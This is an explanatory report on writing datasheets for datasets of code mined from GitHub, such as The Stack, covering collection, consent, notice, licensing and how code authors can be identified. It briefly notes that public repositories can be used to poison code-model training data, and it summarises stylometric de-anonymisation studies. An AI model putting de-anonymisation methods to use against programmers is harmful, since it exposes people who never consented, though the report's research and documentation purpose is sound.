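# Datasheets for datasets of code mined from public repositories: collection, consent, notification and impact

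## How code datasets are made, and why they need documenting

A code dataset is a large collection of source code, the text that programmers write and computers run, gathered for study or for training AI models. The big ones draw mostly on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share their work. Their makers use software to copy code from many millions of projects, a practice called mining, and almost never contact the people who wrote it. Mining is cheap and it works, but it leaves the makers poorly equipped to answer ordinary questions about their data, such as whose code it is and whether those people knew it was being collected.

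### What a miner finds on GitHub

GitHub is a platform that hosts software projects online so that people can work on them together. Its basic unit is the repository, which GitHub's *About repositories* defines as a place to store code, other files and each file's revision history. In October 2025 GitHub counted 630 million projects and more than 180 million users, according to heise online's news report *GitHub*.

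A repository's history consists of commits, which programmers make to save their work. Each commit records changes to one or more files, along with a short message about them. According to GitHub's *Commits*, each commit has a unique ID that identifies the changes, when they were made and who made them. A repository therefore records who did what and when, as well as the code itself. Users can also fork a public repository, which means copying it to another account, usually to alter it or to propose changes to the original. Forks are one reason why the same file can appear in many places on GitHub.

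Many repositories contain a licence file, often named LICENSE, in which the owner sets out what others may do with the code. A permissive licence such as MIT or Apache requires little beyond credit to the author. A copyleft licence such as the GPL requires anyone who builds on the code to put the result under the same licence. Some owners choose no licence, in which case ordinary copyright applies, according to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*, so the author keeps all rights and nobody else may reproduce the code or build on it.

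On GitHub, "public" is a visibility setting that lets everyone on the internet reach a repository. Only the owner and people the owner admits can reach a private one. Under the GitHub terms of service that took effect on 27 April 2026, users who make a repository public let other users view and fork it on the site, and direct GitHub to open the contents to everyone online. The terms put no general restriction on lawful use by third parties. GitHub plainly expects mining, since one clause covers companies that automatically collect public content to train commercial AI. In return, these companies give up any right to stop GitHub from collecting their own public content, unless they have fewer than 700 million monthly users or collect only for academic research.

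A repository's visibility setting determines who may look at its code, but not what they may do with it. Anyone with admin permissions can make a private repository public, and someone who contributed a small fix may have had no part in that decision.

### From a list to a release

The Stack is an open dataset of source code first released in 2022. It is easy to follow how its third version, from July 2026, was made from start to finish, because its makers at the AI company Hugging Face describe the steps in the dataset card, the documentation page that accompanies a dataset on the company's site.

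They first listed every repository that appears in GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events since 2011, and every GitHub address in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code under the French research institute Inria. A program then visited each repository, recorded details such as its number of stars (GitHub's version of a like), and downloaded its current code without the history. It skipped forks with few stars.

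The team then used software to guess each file's programming language and look for a licence that covered it. They removed files under non-permissive licences and kept files for which they found no licence.

The next step was to remove duplicates, which are common because programmers often copy from one another. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that only about one in ten of the files collected for its first version was unique. The third version removed near-duplicates as well as exact copies. The release meant for training keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, normally the copy in the repository with the most stars. A file may therefore remain in the dataset under the name of a popular project that borrowed it, without the name of the person who first wrote it.

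The files left for training then went through a second round of filtering. The team dropped those that looked machine-generated or consisted mostly of data. It also redacted the email addresses, passwords and names that a detector found, replacing them with placeholders.

Finally, the team removed the repositories whose owners had requested removal and put the rest online. Such a request is the only contact in this routine between miners and code authors (people who wrote code in the dataset), and the code author has to make it.

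### The three versions of The Stack

The first two versions of The Stack came from BigCode, a collaboration that ServiceNow Research and Hugging Face announced on 26 September 2022 (ServiceNow, *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*). Several groups were already training large language models to write programs, mostly on data that outsiders could not see. Kocetkov and colleagues wanted a training set that anyone could download, inspect and criticise. They released 3.1 terabytes of permissively licensed code in 30 programming languages. A revision increased the number of languages to 358 (BigCode, *The Stack*, release history).

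BigCode built the second version in 2024 from the Software Heritage archive. The release supplied identifiers for the files, and users had to fetch the contents themselves.

Anton Lozhkov and four colleagues at Hugging Face made the third version, which captures public GitHub, including file contents, as of 7 August 2025. It is mainly for training code models on whole repositories instead of loose files. The full release covers 224 million repositories, a little over a third of the projects that GitHub counted that October, though GitHub's total may well include private ones. The training release is a smaller, cleaned set of 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Only the training release was redacted. In *The Stack v3*, the card for the full release, Hugging Face warns that the files may contain emails, credentials and API keys,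 and makes users responsible for removing them from anything they derive from the data.

The sizes below follow Hugging Face's own comparison of the versions.

| | Version 1 (as revised) | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2022 | 2024 | July 2026 |
| Makers | BigCode | BigCode | Hugging Face |
| Source of the code | GitHub | Software Heritage | GitHub |
| Code dates from, at the latest | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
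| Full size | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Programming languages | 358 | 618 | 713 (770 in the full release) |

Some of these figures differ between sources. BigCode's *The Stack v2*, the card for the second version, gives about 900 billion training tokens, while Hugging Face now gives 550 billion. The larger count may include the GitHub issues, documentation and other text used in training alongside the code. BigCode's release history also gives the size of the revised first version after near-deduplication as 6 terabytes, while the later comparison gives 2.9. Neither difference necessarily means that anyone made a serious mistake, but the figures are hard to use unless someone documents what they count.

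### Who uses the data, and what missing documentation costs

BigCode trained its own StarCoder models on the first two versions of The Stack. Nvidia and JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, have also trained models on them, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article on the third version from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Academic researchers use mined code to study software itself, for example to measure how much of GitHub consists of copies. The DeepLearning.AI article also suggests comparing code from before and after AI assistants became common. Some code datasets are much narrower than The Stack. CodeSearchNet pairs functions in six programming languages with the short descriptions that programmers wrote for them. GitHub has released its own dataset to help people find public repositories with text in languages other than English, as described in Help Net Security's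 *GitHub releases an open dataset for multilingual developer content*.

Many code models are trained on data that outsiders cannot examine. OpenAI trained Codex, an early code model, on 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories. Kocetkov and colleagues point out that the company released neither the data nor any information about its licences. CodeGen's developers released that model, another early one, but not the 217 gigabytes of Python it was trained on.

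Without documentation, researchers who want to repeat the work have to guess how the original team prepared the data, and that preparation can change the results. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on different subsets of their Python code, and removing near-duplicates improved performance in every experiment. If a team doesn't report that step, a reader may credit the model's design with a gain that came from cleaner data. A company that adopts the model also cannot find out whether it was trained on copyleft code, which matters because some copyleft advocates argue that such a model must obey the copyleft terms. Programmers cannot find out whether their own code was used.

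Mistakes also last longer when outsiders cannot inspect a dataset. In the first version of The Stack, BigCode wrongly counted three weak copyleft licences (MPL, LGPL and EPL) as permissive, although they impose some conditions on derived works. Someone pointed this out after the experiments were over, and BigCode removed the files. They made up less than 0.5 percent of the Python code, and Kocetkov and colleagues did not rerun the experiments. An outsider could hardly have pointed out the same mistake in Codex's training data. But openness does not guarantee that mistakes are found quickly. A bug in the second version's deduplication discarded more files than BigCode intended, and it was discovered only when the team was building the third.

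The best-known remedy is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed for every dataset in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They observe that in the electronics industry every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a dataset's datasheet, the creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what people should and should not do with it. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill the sheet in, because creators benefit from having to think the answers through. Users can then judge whether the data suits their purpose. Gebru and colleagues also hoped that datasheets would serve the people whose data is in the dataset.

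### People whom nobody asked

The analogy with datasheets for electronic components is weakest for the people who wrote the code. A manufacturer can measure the capacitors it makes, but code miners did not write the code they collect, and they know very little about the people who did.

Gebru and colleagues count a dataset as relating to people if it contains text written by people, so source code qualifies even without the comments and names inside it. The creators then have to say whether those people were notified and whether they consented, and reproduce the exact wording of both the notice and the consent. A psychologist who ran a survey can paste in the consent form. Gebru and colleagues did foresee data from websites, and they advise creators to answer as many questions as they can when some are unanswerable. But the central difficulty in writing a datasheet for mined code is that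 the questions work best for creators who can say who is in the data and what those people were told beforehand, while code miners usually deal with millions of people they never contacted.

A miner may know little about the people whose code it collects. The card for the third version identifies them only as GitHub users whose repositories were public at the time of the crawl. Hugging Face counts repositories, files, tokens and languages, but not people. Even GitHub has limited information about its users, since it requires an email address to open an account but not a real name, and accepts users from the age of 13. Hugging Face's preview of the training release displays ten repositories, including a calculator, a navigation-bar exercise, a music survey and two personal portfolios. Ten rows cannot prove anything about all 173 million, but they give some reason to doubt that the people in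 the dataset are mainly professionals who publish software for others to use.

Authorship is also getting harder to determine. AI agents, programs that carry out coding tasks largely on their own, now draft much of the code on GitHub. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported that more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The third version's crawl ended before this surge, though it too must contain much code that AI models helped to write. Whoever mines GitHub next will have to explain what "the people in the data" means for code that a machine wrote and a person approved.

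In a forum thread of the open-source project NixOS, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor complained that the dataset included all of the project's repositories. The contributor did not consent and could not request removal, because that required higher privileges in the organisation. Another participant asked why anyone would contribute to a project under the MIT licence, which permits copying, and then object when someone copies it.

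## The questions a datasheet asks

In the final version, which Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, a datasheet consists of answers to 57 questions in seven parts. The parts roughly follow the life of a dataset, from the reasons for making it to its maintenance after release. Each part ends with "Any other comments?", so 50 of the questions are about specific topics.

Gebru and colleagues intended the list to be flexible, so creators may skip questions that do not apply. Some questions will be less relevant to a product team documenting an internal dataset than to academics releasing data to the public.

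| Part | Questions | Only if the dataset relates to people | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | 0 | Why the dataset exists, who made it, who paid |
| Composition | 16 | 3 | What it contains and what is missing |
| Collection process | 12 | 5 | How the creators got the data and what they told the people in it |
| Preprocessing, cleaning, labelling | 4 | 0 | What the creators changed afterwards |
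| Uses | 6 | 0 | What the data is and is not good for |
| Distribution | 7 | 0 | Who can get it, and on what terms |
| Maintenance | 8 | 1 | Who looks after it |
| Total | 57 | 9 | |

### From motivation to maintenance

In the short motivation section, creators explain what gap they wanted to fill, who they are, on whose behalf they worked and who funded them, including the name and number of any grant. Gebru and colleagues included funding so that readers would know whose interests are behind a dataset. The answers for The Stack depend on the version.

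Composition is the longest part. Creators first say what an "instance", a single item of the dataset, represents. This is harder than it looks for code, because an instance could be a file, a repository or a commit, and every later count depends on the choice. Creators then state whether the dataset holds all possible instances or only a sample. If it is a sample, they name the larger set, say whether the sample represents it and describe how they checked. "Public code from GitHub" is not an adequate answer, because readers learn nothing from it about the repositories that the crawler never reached.

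Other composition questions cover labels, missing information, links between instances, recommended splits into training and test data, and errors or redundancies. Duplicate files belong under redundancies, and text that the creators redacted belongs under missing information. If a dataset relies on outside resources, its creators say whether those resources will stay available and unchanged, whether an official archived copy exists, and what fees or restrictions apply. The second version of The Stack, for example, relied on outside resources because it came without file contents. Creators also report confidential material and anything that might offend or distress a reader.

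The three main questions in the preprocessing part are what the creators changed, whether they kept the raw data, and whether others can get the software they used. If the datasheet links to that software, outsiders are much more likely to spot errors like the deduplication bug in The Stack's second version.

In the section on uses, creators list the tasks the data has been used for, others it might suit and any it should not be used for. They also consider whether anything about the data could lead later users to treat people unfairly or cause legal or financial harm, and how those users could prevent this. Gebru and colleagues admit that creators cannot anticipate every use.

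The distribution part has one question about the licence on the dataset as a whole and another about restrictions that third parties have placed on individual items. Both questions are necessary for code because each file keeps the terms its author chose, even if the dataset creator picks a single licence for the collection. Creators also say how and when they will release the data and whether export controls apply.

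The maintenance questions cover the host, a contact address, a list of corrections, plans for updates (including deletions), support for older versions and ways for outsiders to contribute. If a repository disappears from the newest version of a code dataset but remains in an older one that is still online, the creators should say so here.

### The collection part, question by question

The collection part matters most for mined code because it contains the questions on notice, consent and impact. These are its twelve questions, shortened and in order.

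1. **How did you acquire the data in each instance?** The creators may have observed it directly, as with raw text, received it from the people concerned, as in a survey, or inferred it from other data. If people reported it or the creators inferred it, they explain whether and how they validated it. In The Stack, the code itself is observed, but software guessed each file's programming language, and that guess needs checking.
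2. **What mechanisms or procedures did you use?** Examples include sensors, human curation and software. The follow-up is how the creators validated them. A miner would explain how the team knows that its crawler fetched what it was supposed to fetch.
3. **If the dataset is a sample, what was the sampling strategy?** Creators say whether they followed a fixed rule or drew items at random, and with what probabilities.
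4. **Who collected the data, and how did you pay them?** The question is aimed at students, contractors and crowdworkers. In a mining project the honest answer is usually a few engineers and a program.
5. **Over what period did you collect the data, and does that match the period in which people created it?** If the periods differ, creators describe both. A crawl can take a few weeks and bring in code from more than a decade.
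6. **Did anyone conduct an ethical review?** Creators describe the process and its outcome, and link to supporting documents.
7. **Did you get the data from the individuals directly, or through third parties or other sources such as websites?**
8. **Did you notify the individuals about the collection?** Creators describe or show how they gave notice, and link to its exact wording or reproduce it.
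9. **Did the individuals consent to the collection and use of their data?** Creators describe how they requested consent and how people gave it, and again supply the exact wording.
10. **If you obtained consent, can people revoke it, either altogether or for certain uses?** Creators describe the mechanism and link to it.
11. **Has anyone analysed the potential impact of the dataset and its use on the people in it?** Gebru and colleagues give a data protection impact analysis as an example. Creators report the outcome and link to the documents.
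12. **Any other comments?**

Gebru and colleagues reworded their questions to discourage bare yes-or-no answers, and the follow-up questions discourage them most. Suppose a miner answers the consent question with "Yes, users accepted GitHub's terms". The miner then has to provide the wording that users accepted, so a reader can check whether it covers copying code into a training set. The miner also has to provide the text of any notice. "We announced the dataset publicly" may be true, but a reader might find that the announcement was written only for people who want to download the data, not for the people who wrote the code.

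But the follow-up questions don't require creators to say when they gave notice or how many people it reached, so creators could answer yes even if they only posted on their own blog after the release. Creators are free to add a date and an estimate of reach, which would fix this.

The question on revoking consent applies only where creators obtained consent. The makers of The Stack did not ask code authors, but they let repository owners request removal, and no question on the list fits that arrangement exactly. The removal process probably still belongs under revocation, after a plain statement that nobody was asked beforehand. A creator who reads the question literally could skip it and leave out the one mechanism that code authors can use.

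### Nine questions that depend on one judgement

Nine of the 57 questions apply only if the dataset relates to people. Three in the composition part cover whether the dataset identifies subpopulations such as age groups, whether a reader could identify individuals from it, and whether it contains sensitive data such as political opinions or health information. Five in the collection part cover source, notice, consent, revocation and impact. The last, in the maintenance part, covers limits on how long the creators may keep the data.

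In the composition and collection parts, the questions about people come at the end, after a line that lets creators skip the rest of the part if the dataset does not relate to people. Creators who decide that code does not relate to people can therefore skip nearly all the questions on identity, notice, consent and impact. Read strictly, the instruction also covers the "Any other comments?" question at the end of both parts.

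The creator still has to answer a few relevant questions about ethical review, confidential data, third-party restrictions and possible harms from later use. But they could follow the instructions faithfully and never state whether anyone contacted the people who wrote the code.

Gebru and colleagues evidently did not want that, since their broad reading counts source code as relating to people. But they only recommend this reading, in the introduction to the composition part, and a creator who has just the list of questions, copied from someone else's template, may never see it. A miner who disagrees with the reading should at least record that judgement and the reasons for it, so that readers can tell whether the miner considered the matter or forgot it.

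### How the list came about

Gebru and colleagues worked on the questions for about two years. They drafted a first list from their own experience with datasets and their misuse, then tested it by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets: Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs, and Pang and Lee's polarity dataset of film reviews. The exercise revealed gaps, repetition and unclear wording in the questions. They had picked these datasets largely because the original creators had documented them unusually well, so the exercise tested the questions better than it tested how hard they are to answer for a poorly documented crawl.

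Next they gave the list to product teams at two large American technology companies, helped some of them fill it in and noted where the questions did not work. They also posted a draft online in March 2018 and received comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers. A team of lawyers reviewed the questions too.

The March 2018 draft had a separate part called "Legal & Ethical Considerations", in which Gebru and colleagues asked about people more plainly than they did later. If a dataset related to people "or was generated by people", they asked whether those people had been informed. They listed writing among the examples, so the question clearly covered source code. They also asked what privacy guarantees people had received, a question missing from the final list, and whether the dataset complied with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

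Gebru and colleagues at first put the legal and ethical questions in a separate part of the datasheet. They later moved these questions into the other parts because product teams were more likely to answer them when they came up at the relevant stage of the work. Lawyers objected to direct questions about compliance, so Gebru and colleagues replaced these with factual questions whose answers would help someone else judge compliance.

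It mostly helps code miners that a datasheet doesn't require them to judge whether their collection was legal. An engineer can't say with any authority whether mining GitHub is lawful in Europe, and a company's lawyers would be unlikely to let the engineer try. But the engineer can say whether anyone sent a notice, what it contained and whether people could object. The drawback is that a datasheet can be complete and truthful without addressing whether the collection was legal, so readers who need to know that have to work it out themselves.

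By January 2020 the draft was close to its final form, but Gebru and colleagues still asked dataset creators what resources they had used to collect the data, a question later dropped. The question is a fair one for anyone who crawls a couple of hundred million repositories, and they can still answer it under "Any other comments?".

The other difference is that "Does the dataset relate to people?" used to be a separate question, which creators had to answer under both composition and collection. The same wording appears in the copy of the list in *Appendix A*, a compilation of documentation questions from Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops good practice for AI. In the final text, it is only a condition for skipping ahead. Gebru and colleagues added helpful advice to read it broadly, but creators no longer have to write down an answer.

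The final text also lacks a passage from the 2018 draft that describes the miner's situation well. Gebru and colleagues observed there that creators often scrape data and cannot gather demographic details or consent, but suggested that some context might still be available. With the archive of emails from the energy company Enron, for instance, one might know nothing about a particular employee but something about the workforce as a whole. The advice is still useful for mining GitHub, where a dataset's creator can't describe each code author but can report what is known about GitHub's users in general.

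### When to answer, and what to do about gaps

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions on composition and collection before they gather any data, and to answer them once they have finished. They recommend the same for preprocessing. The answers on distribution and maintenance should be ready before the release. Reading the questions early gives creators a chance to change their plans. For example, a miner who reads them before the crawl still has time to arrange advance notice, rather than having to report afterward that nobody received any.

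If a dataset changes only occasionally, each new version should come with an updated datasheet. Gebru and colleagues concede that the list of questions may suit constantly changing datasets less well. Code datasets can fall between these two cases, because their makers may keep removing repositories on request between major versions. The datasheet should at least be dated and name the version it describes.

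Creators will not know the answer to every question. Gebru and colleagues marked some answers "unknown" in their example datasheet for the film reviews, because they had not made the dataset and the existing documentation did not help. In the 2018 draft, they also warn that organisations might hold back an imperfect datasheet to finish it.

It helps for a datasheet to distinguish between "no", "not known" and "does not apply". If a miner leaves the question about notification blank, a reader might take the blank to mean any of the three.

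Some omissions are deliberate. Gebru and colleagues noted in 2018 that extra detail in a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal trouble or bad publicity, and this is especially true of answers about consent. A company that writes "we did not ask anyone" gives journalists and opposing lawyers a sentence to quote. Gebru and colleagues hoped that creators would gain a reputation for openness in return. That may be enough to persuade a research collaboration that wants to be seen as the open alternative, but probably not a company that has never published its training data.

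Writing a datasheet takes time, which makes automation tempting despite the objections of Gebru and colleagues. Their 2018 draft did suggest an interactive survey, but its software would only format the creator's answers into a finished document.

Recent experiments give another reason for caution. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could read a paper about a dataset and fill in its description in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. They assembled 602 papers, had people check the correct answers for 102 of them, and compared 24 systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole paper in a single pass, scored highest, ahead of more elaborate systems that split the job into steps. All the systems had most trouble with long answers that combine information from several places, such as a description of how the creators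 collected the data. Arda and colleagues call current systems "far from reliable" on these.

Stronger models have appeared since and may well read papers better, but much of the difficulty is that the papers don't contain the information. In the papers that people had checked, about 36 percent of the fields on responsible use had no documented answer, compared with 12 percent of the basic descriptive fields. Fewer than a quarter of all the papers reported when the data was collected. When a date is missing, a plausible guess from a model would be worse than a blank field.

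Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, accepts that automatic tools often introduce errors but argues that poor documentation is better than none. That seems right for an old dataset whose makers have moved on, but it is a weak excuse for documenting a new one poorly. Software may as well count the files in a code dataset and tally the licences it detects, but only the team knows whether it considered contacting code authors and why it decided against it.

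### What other templates ask

Several other templates are alternatives to the datasheet or build on it, and they differ greatly in how they treat sampling, notice and consent.

The Hugging Face dataset card is the documentation format that readers of code datasets meet most often. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a free-text report, similar to a datasheet, that Hugging Face encourages creators to write. Google's Data Cards are structured summaries of the details people need over the course of a project. Gebru and colleagues call the one Google published with its Open Images dataset a lightweight datasheet. In both formats, the amount of detail depends largely on what the creator chooses to include.

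Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed Data Statements for language data in 2018, and Partnership on AI reproduces the scheme. Creators explain which texts they chose and why, and describe the language variety, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the speakers themselves, including age, gender, native language and socio-economic status. A code miner knows almost none of this. Creators also report the number of different speakers, which has no direct equivalent in the datasheet because its creators count instances, not people. If a dataset is built from existing ones, its creators attach the data statements of the sources in a provenance appendix. The scheme doesn't cover notice or consent.

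*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* fits mined code better than Gebru and colleagues' datasheet because Fröhling, Sen and colleagues (2023) designed it for data from online platforms. They work mostly in the social sciences, where survey researchers have long catalogued the ways a study can go wrong. They kept the datasheet questions that suited platform data and added others, for a total of 42. The questions cover how the platform's terms of service and social norms shaped the data, what the dataset's creators know about the platform's users, which groups their selection rules left out and whether the data includes information on minors. Gebru and colleagues do not ask about platform terms or minors, and both matter for a site that accepts users from the age of 13.

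Fröhling and colleagues ask how people consented, which assumes that they did. They give better guidance in their manual, where they tell creators to explain how people can request removal of their data and how the dataset will be updated when individuals or platforms withdraw material from public view. The second point is relevant to code because owners often delete repositories or make them private. The datasheet has no separate question about notification.

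Croissant is a structured file format that lets search engines find a dataset and lets software load it. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every file to include basic facts such as a name, description, licence, creator and publication date. A file can also record where the data came from and the conditions on its use. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an extension for responsible AI, adds 20 properties, including the type of collection (with web scraping as one option), its timeframe, missing data, sensitive information, biases and social impact. Six of the 20 concern labelling, and one of those covers the labellers' demographics. No property is devoted to sampling, notice or consent.

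That omission now has some practical importance. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, now requires responsible-AI information in the Croissant file of every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets track, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Reviewers will see a flag on submissions that lack it. The organisers chose a minimal set of fields on matters such as limitations, biases and intended use. A team could probably meet the requirement for a dataset of mined code without saying whether the people who wrote the code knew about it.

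Appel's 2025 proposal adds four security questions to the datasheet: whether the dataset's purpose makes attacks more likely, whether the creators took measures against attacks, whether there is a list of known successful attacks, and whether security updates will follow. One attack Appel discusses is poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to corrupt the model. Code from public repositories is an obvious target because anyone can publish a repository and wait for a crawler to collect it. Appel also notes that public answers may help attackers.

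| Template | Sampling | Notice | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet (2021) | Larger set, representativeness, strategy | Whether and how, with exact wording | Whether and how, with exact wording; revocation |
| Hugging Face dataset card | Depends on the creator | Depends on the creator | Depends on the creator |
| Data Statements | Which texts, and why | Nothing | Nothing |
| Google's Data Cards | Depends on the creator | Depends on the creator | Depends on the creator |
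| Total Error Sheets | Strategy; groups left out | No separate question | How people consented; the manual adds revocation and removal |
| Croissant with responsible-AI extension | No dedicated property | No dedicated property | No dedicated property |
| Appel's security questions | Nothing beyond the datasheet | Nothing beyond the datasheet | Nothing beyond the datasheet |

### Which template to use

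Anyone who releases a large dataset of mined code to the public should write the full datasheet, because none of the other question lists has a separate question on notice or requires creators to show the wording that people saw. A careful creator would also report the number of code authors, or an honest estimate, as in Data Statements, and answer the questions on minors and removal in Total Error Sheets.

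Researchers who mine GitHub to study programmers rather than to train a model may do better to start from Total Error Sheets. Their main risk is wrongly generalising from the people in the sample to programmers in general, and Fröhling and colleagues designed their template around that kind of error. They would still need to add the datasheet's question about whether people were notified.

A team that filters or relabels an existing dataset such as The Stack can borrow the idea of the provenance appendix by attaching or linking to the source dataset's documentation and answering the datasheet questions for its own changes. Even though someone else did the crawling, the team shouldn't answer "not applicable" to the consent question, because the code still has the same authors.

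The dataset card and the Croissant file are also worth having. Most users will see the card first, so it should carry the main facts and a prominent link to the datasheet. The Croissant file makes the dataset easier to find and load, and some conferences require it. A Data Card suits colleagues on a project who need a quick summary. Appel's questions make most sense for datasets used to train code models, where a poisoned file could influence software that other people run.

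## Deciding who can be identified in the code

How far a datasheet for mined code has to deal with people depends on two questions. The first is whether the dataset relates to people, since nine of the 57 questions apply only if it does. The second is one of those nine, and asks whether a reader could identify individuals from the dataset, either directly or in combination with other data. For The Stack, the answer to both is yes, but the second answer needs explanation because the third version removed names from one part of the data and kept them in another.

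The first question is easy to answer because Gebru and colleagues count any text written by people, with no exception for short files, files without comments or files by unknown authors. Code generated by a program may not count, but a miner can't identify it with much confidence. Hugging Face flags generated files in the full release of the third version and warns that the flag may be unreliable.

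A code dataset can also identify people who wrote none of the code. For *SantaCoder*, a report on an early BigCode model, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) searched the Python, Java and JavaScript files of The Stack's first version for email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys. Half of the affected files had only one such item, but one affected JavaScript file in a thousand had about 200 or more. Some of the files with many items stored email addresses as a kind of database. The owners of those addresses could be customers or club members who have never heard of GitHub.

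In the second question, Gebru and colleagues ask about "one or more natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, so one identifiable person is enough for a yes. The creators then have to describe how people could be identified, which can happen in several ways in code.

### Routes from a file to a person

The simplest way to identify people in the code is by account name. Each row in the third version's training release describes one repository and gives its GitHub path, which consists of the owner's account name and the project's name. Seven of the ten repositories in Hugging Face's preview belong to accounts whose names look like a first name and surname run together. Other account names are pseudonyms or the names of teams. Each row also records whether an organisation owns the repository, so Hugging Face could quickly count the distinct personal accounts. That count would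 miss people who contributed only to someone else's project and count anyone with two accounts twice, but it would be much better than having no estimate of the number of code authors.

Commit records can also identify people, since they normally include the programmer's name and email address. The third version's crawler collected no history, so the dataset doesn't contain these names and addresses. But each row has the ID of the commit from which the crawler took its snapshot, and anyone who looks up that ID on GitHub can see who made the commit, as long as the repository is still public. The dataset can therefore identify people "in combination with other data". Deleting the account name from each row would achieve little, since the commit ID and GitHub's numeric ID for the repository would still lead to the repository.

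A dataset of commits raises the issue more directly, because such datasets are often collected for their record of who changed what. The names in these records are not always reliable. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (Ravich and Fire, 2026) cites a study by Holtgrave and colleagues of 50,328 critical open-source projects, which found that attackers could hijack more than 573,000 email addresses and forge past contributions. Only 2 percent of users signed all their commits cryptographically. A commit therefore identifies the person it names, who usually but not necessarily wrote the code.

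Inside the files, names appear most often in the copyright header, a notice at the top that gives the year, the copyright holder and often an email address. *StarCoder* (Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how BigCode paid crowdworkers to mark personal information in about 12,000 code samples. They marked 3,105 names in licence headers and 2,477 elsewhere, not counting made-up names used as examples. Names also appear in comments, and usernames appear in links to social media profiles.

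A password or secret key can reveal who someone is without naming them, because anyone who uses it to get into an account or service may find out whose it is. An IP address can likewise identify a machine, and sometimes the household or office that uses it.

| Route to a person | Third version, training release | Third version, full release |
|---|---|---|
| Account name in the repository path | In every row | In every row |
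| Name and email in commit records | Absent, but the commit ID leads to them | Absent, but the commit ID leads to them |
| Names and emails in copyright headers | Replaced where detected | Present |
| Names and emails in comments and other text | Replaced where detected | Present |
| Usernames inside files | Present | Present |
| Passwords, keys and IP addresses | Replaced where detected | Present |
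| Writing style | Present | Present |

### Writing style

Even after a team removes every name, address and account from its dataset, the code reflects each programmer's habits, such as how they name variables, how deeply they nest conditions, and whether they write a task as one long function or several short ones. Researchers use stylometry, the measurement of such habits, to match code to the person who wrote it.

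In the best-known study, *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) collected C++ programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which thousands of people solved the same problems, so differences between entries came mostly from the contestants. They turned each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its statements fit inside one another, and measured its structure along with the author's vocabulary and layout. Eight files per person, averaging 70 lines each, were enough to train the classifier. It picked the right author out of 250 people 98 percent of the time, and out of 1,600 people about 94 percent. Layout accounted for only 1 percent of the 928 most useful features, so a tool that tidies indentation and spacing wouldn't hide much. Skilled programmers were easier to recognise than beginners.

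Results on contest code overstate the accuracy of authorship attribution, because each entry has a single author and stands alone. Code in shared repositories consists of small edits by many people, and Ravich and Fire cite several studies in which accuracy fell sharply on such code. The newer results are more useful to a dataset creator because some of them come from GitHub.

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven code models to recognise 463 developers from about 12,000 pieces of code. The hardest material came from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, where accuracy was 64 percent on C++ solutions and 94 percent on C#. They attribute the gap to many C++ users solving the same problem in a similar style. That is plausible, but there were also 142 C++ authors and only four C# authors, and four people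 are easier to tell apart. Two of their other findings are more useful here. Snippets below 200 tokens carried too little style to identify an author, and most errors occurred where different authors used the same idioms.

In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) used general-purpose chat models without further training. They gave a model a piece of code and one reference sample from each candidate author, and asked which sample was most similar in style. A model can't read 500 samples at once, so they ran a knockout tournament in groups of up to twelve, which reduced 500 candidates to 42, then 4, then 1. The data was recent C++ code from GitHub repositories with a single contributor. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro named the right author out of 500 in 65 percent of 300 trials, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing. With 686 Java authors, the best accuracy was 68.7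 percent.

In the intermediate rounds, the true author was still among the last 42 in 92 percent of the trials and among the last four in 79 percent. Someone who also knows what country a programmer lives in, or what they work on, may be able to identify them from such a shortlist. Some of this success may come from similarities between files of the same project, such as shared libraries, rather than from personal style. However, the models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available to anyone.

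Ravich and Fire studied single commits, which are much shorter than files. They collected 398,505 commits that 4,474 Linux kernel developers made over more than two decades, trained a model on part of them, and tested it on commits by developers who did not appear in the training data. The model judges whether two commits have the same author, but doesn't name the author. It reached an ROC AUC of 0.93, which means that it rated a random same-author pair as more similar than a random different-author pair 93 percent of the time. Commit messages contributed more on average than the code did, so a dataset that includes messages is more revealing than one with code alone. The model was meant to catch attackers who push changes from a stolen account, but it could also link two accounts that a person wants to keep separate. It would be poor at finding one person among many, because a test that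 wrongly matched 5 percent of strangers would produce more than 200 false matches among 4,474 developers.

| Study | Material | Candidate authors | Reference code per author | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2015 | Contest C++ | 250 | 8 files | 98% correct |
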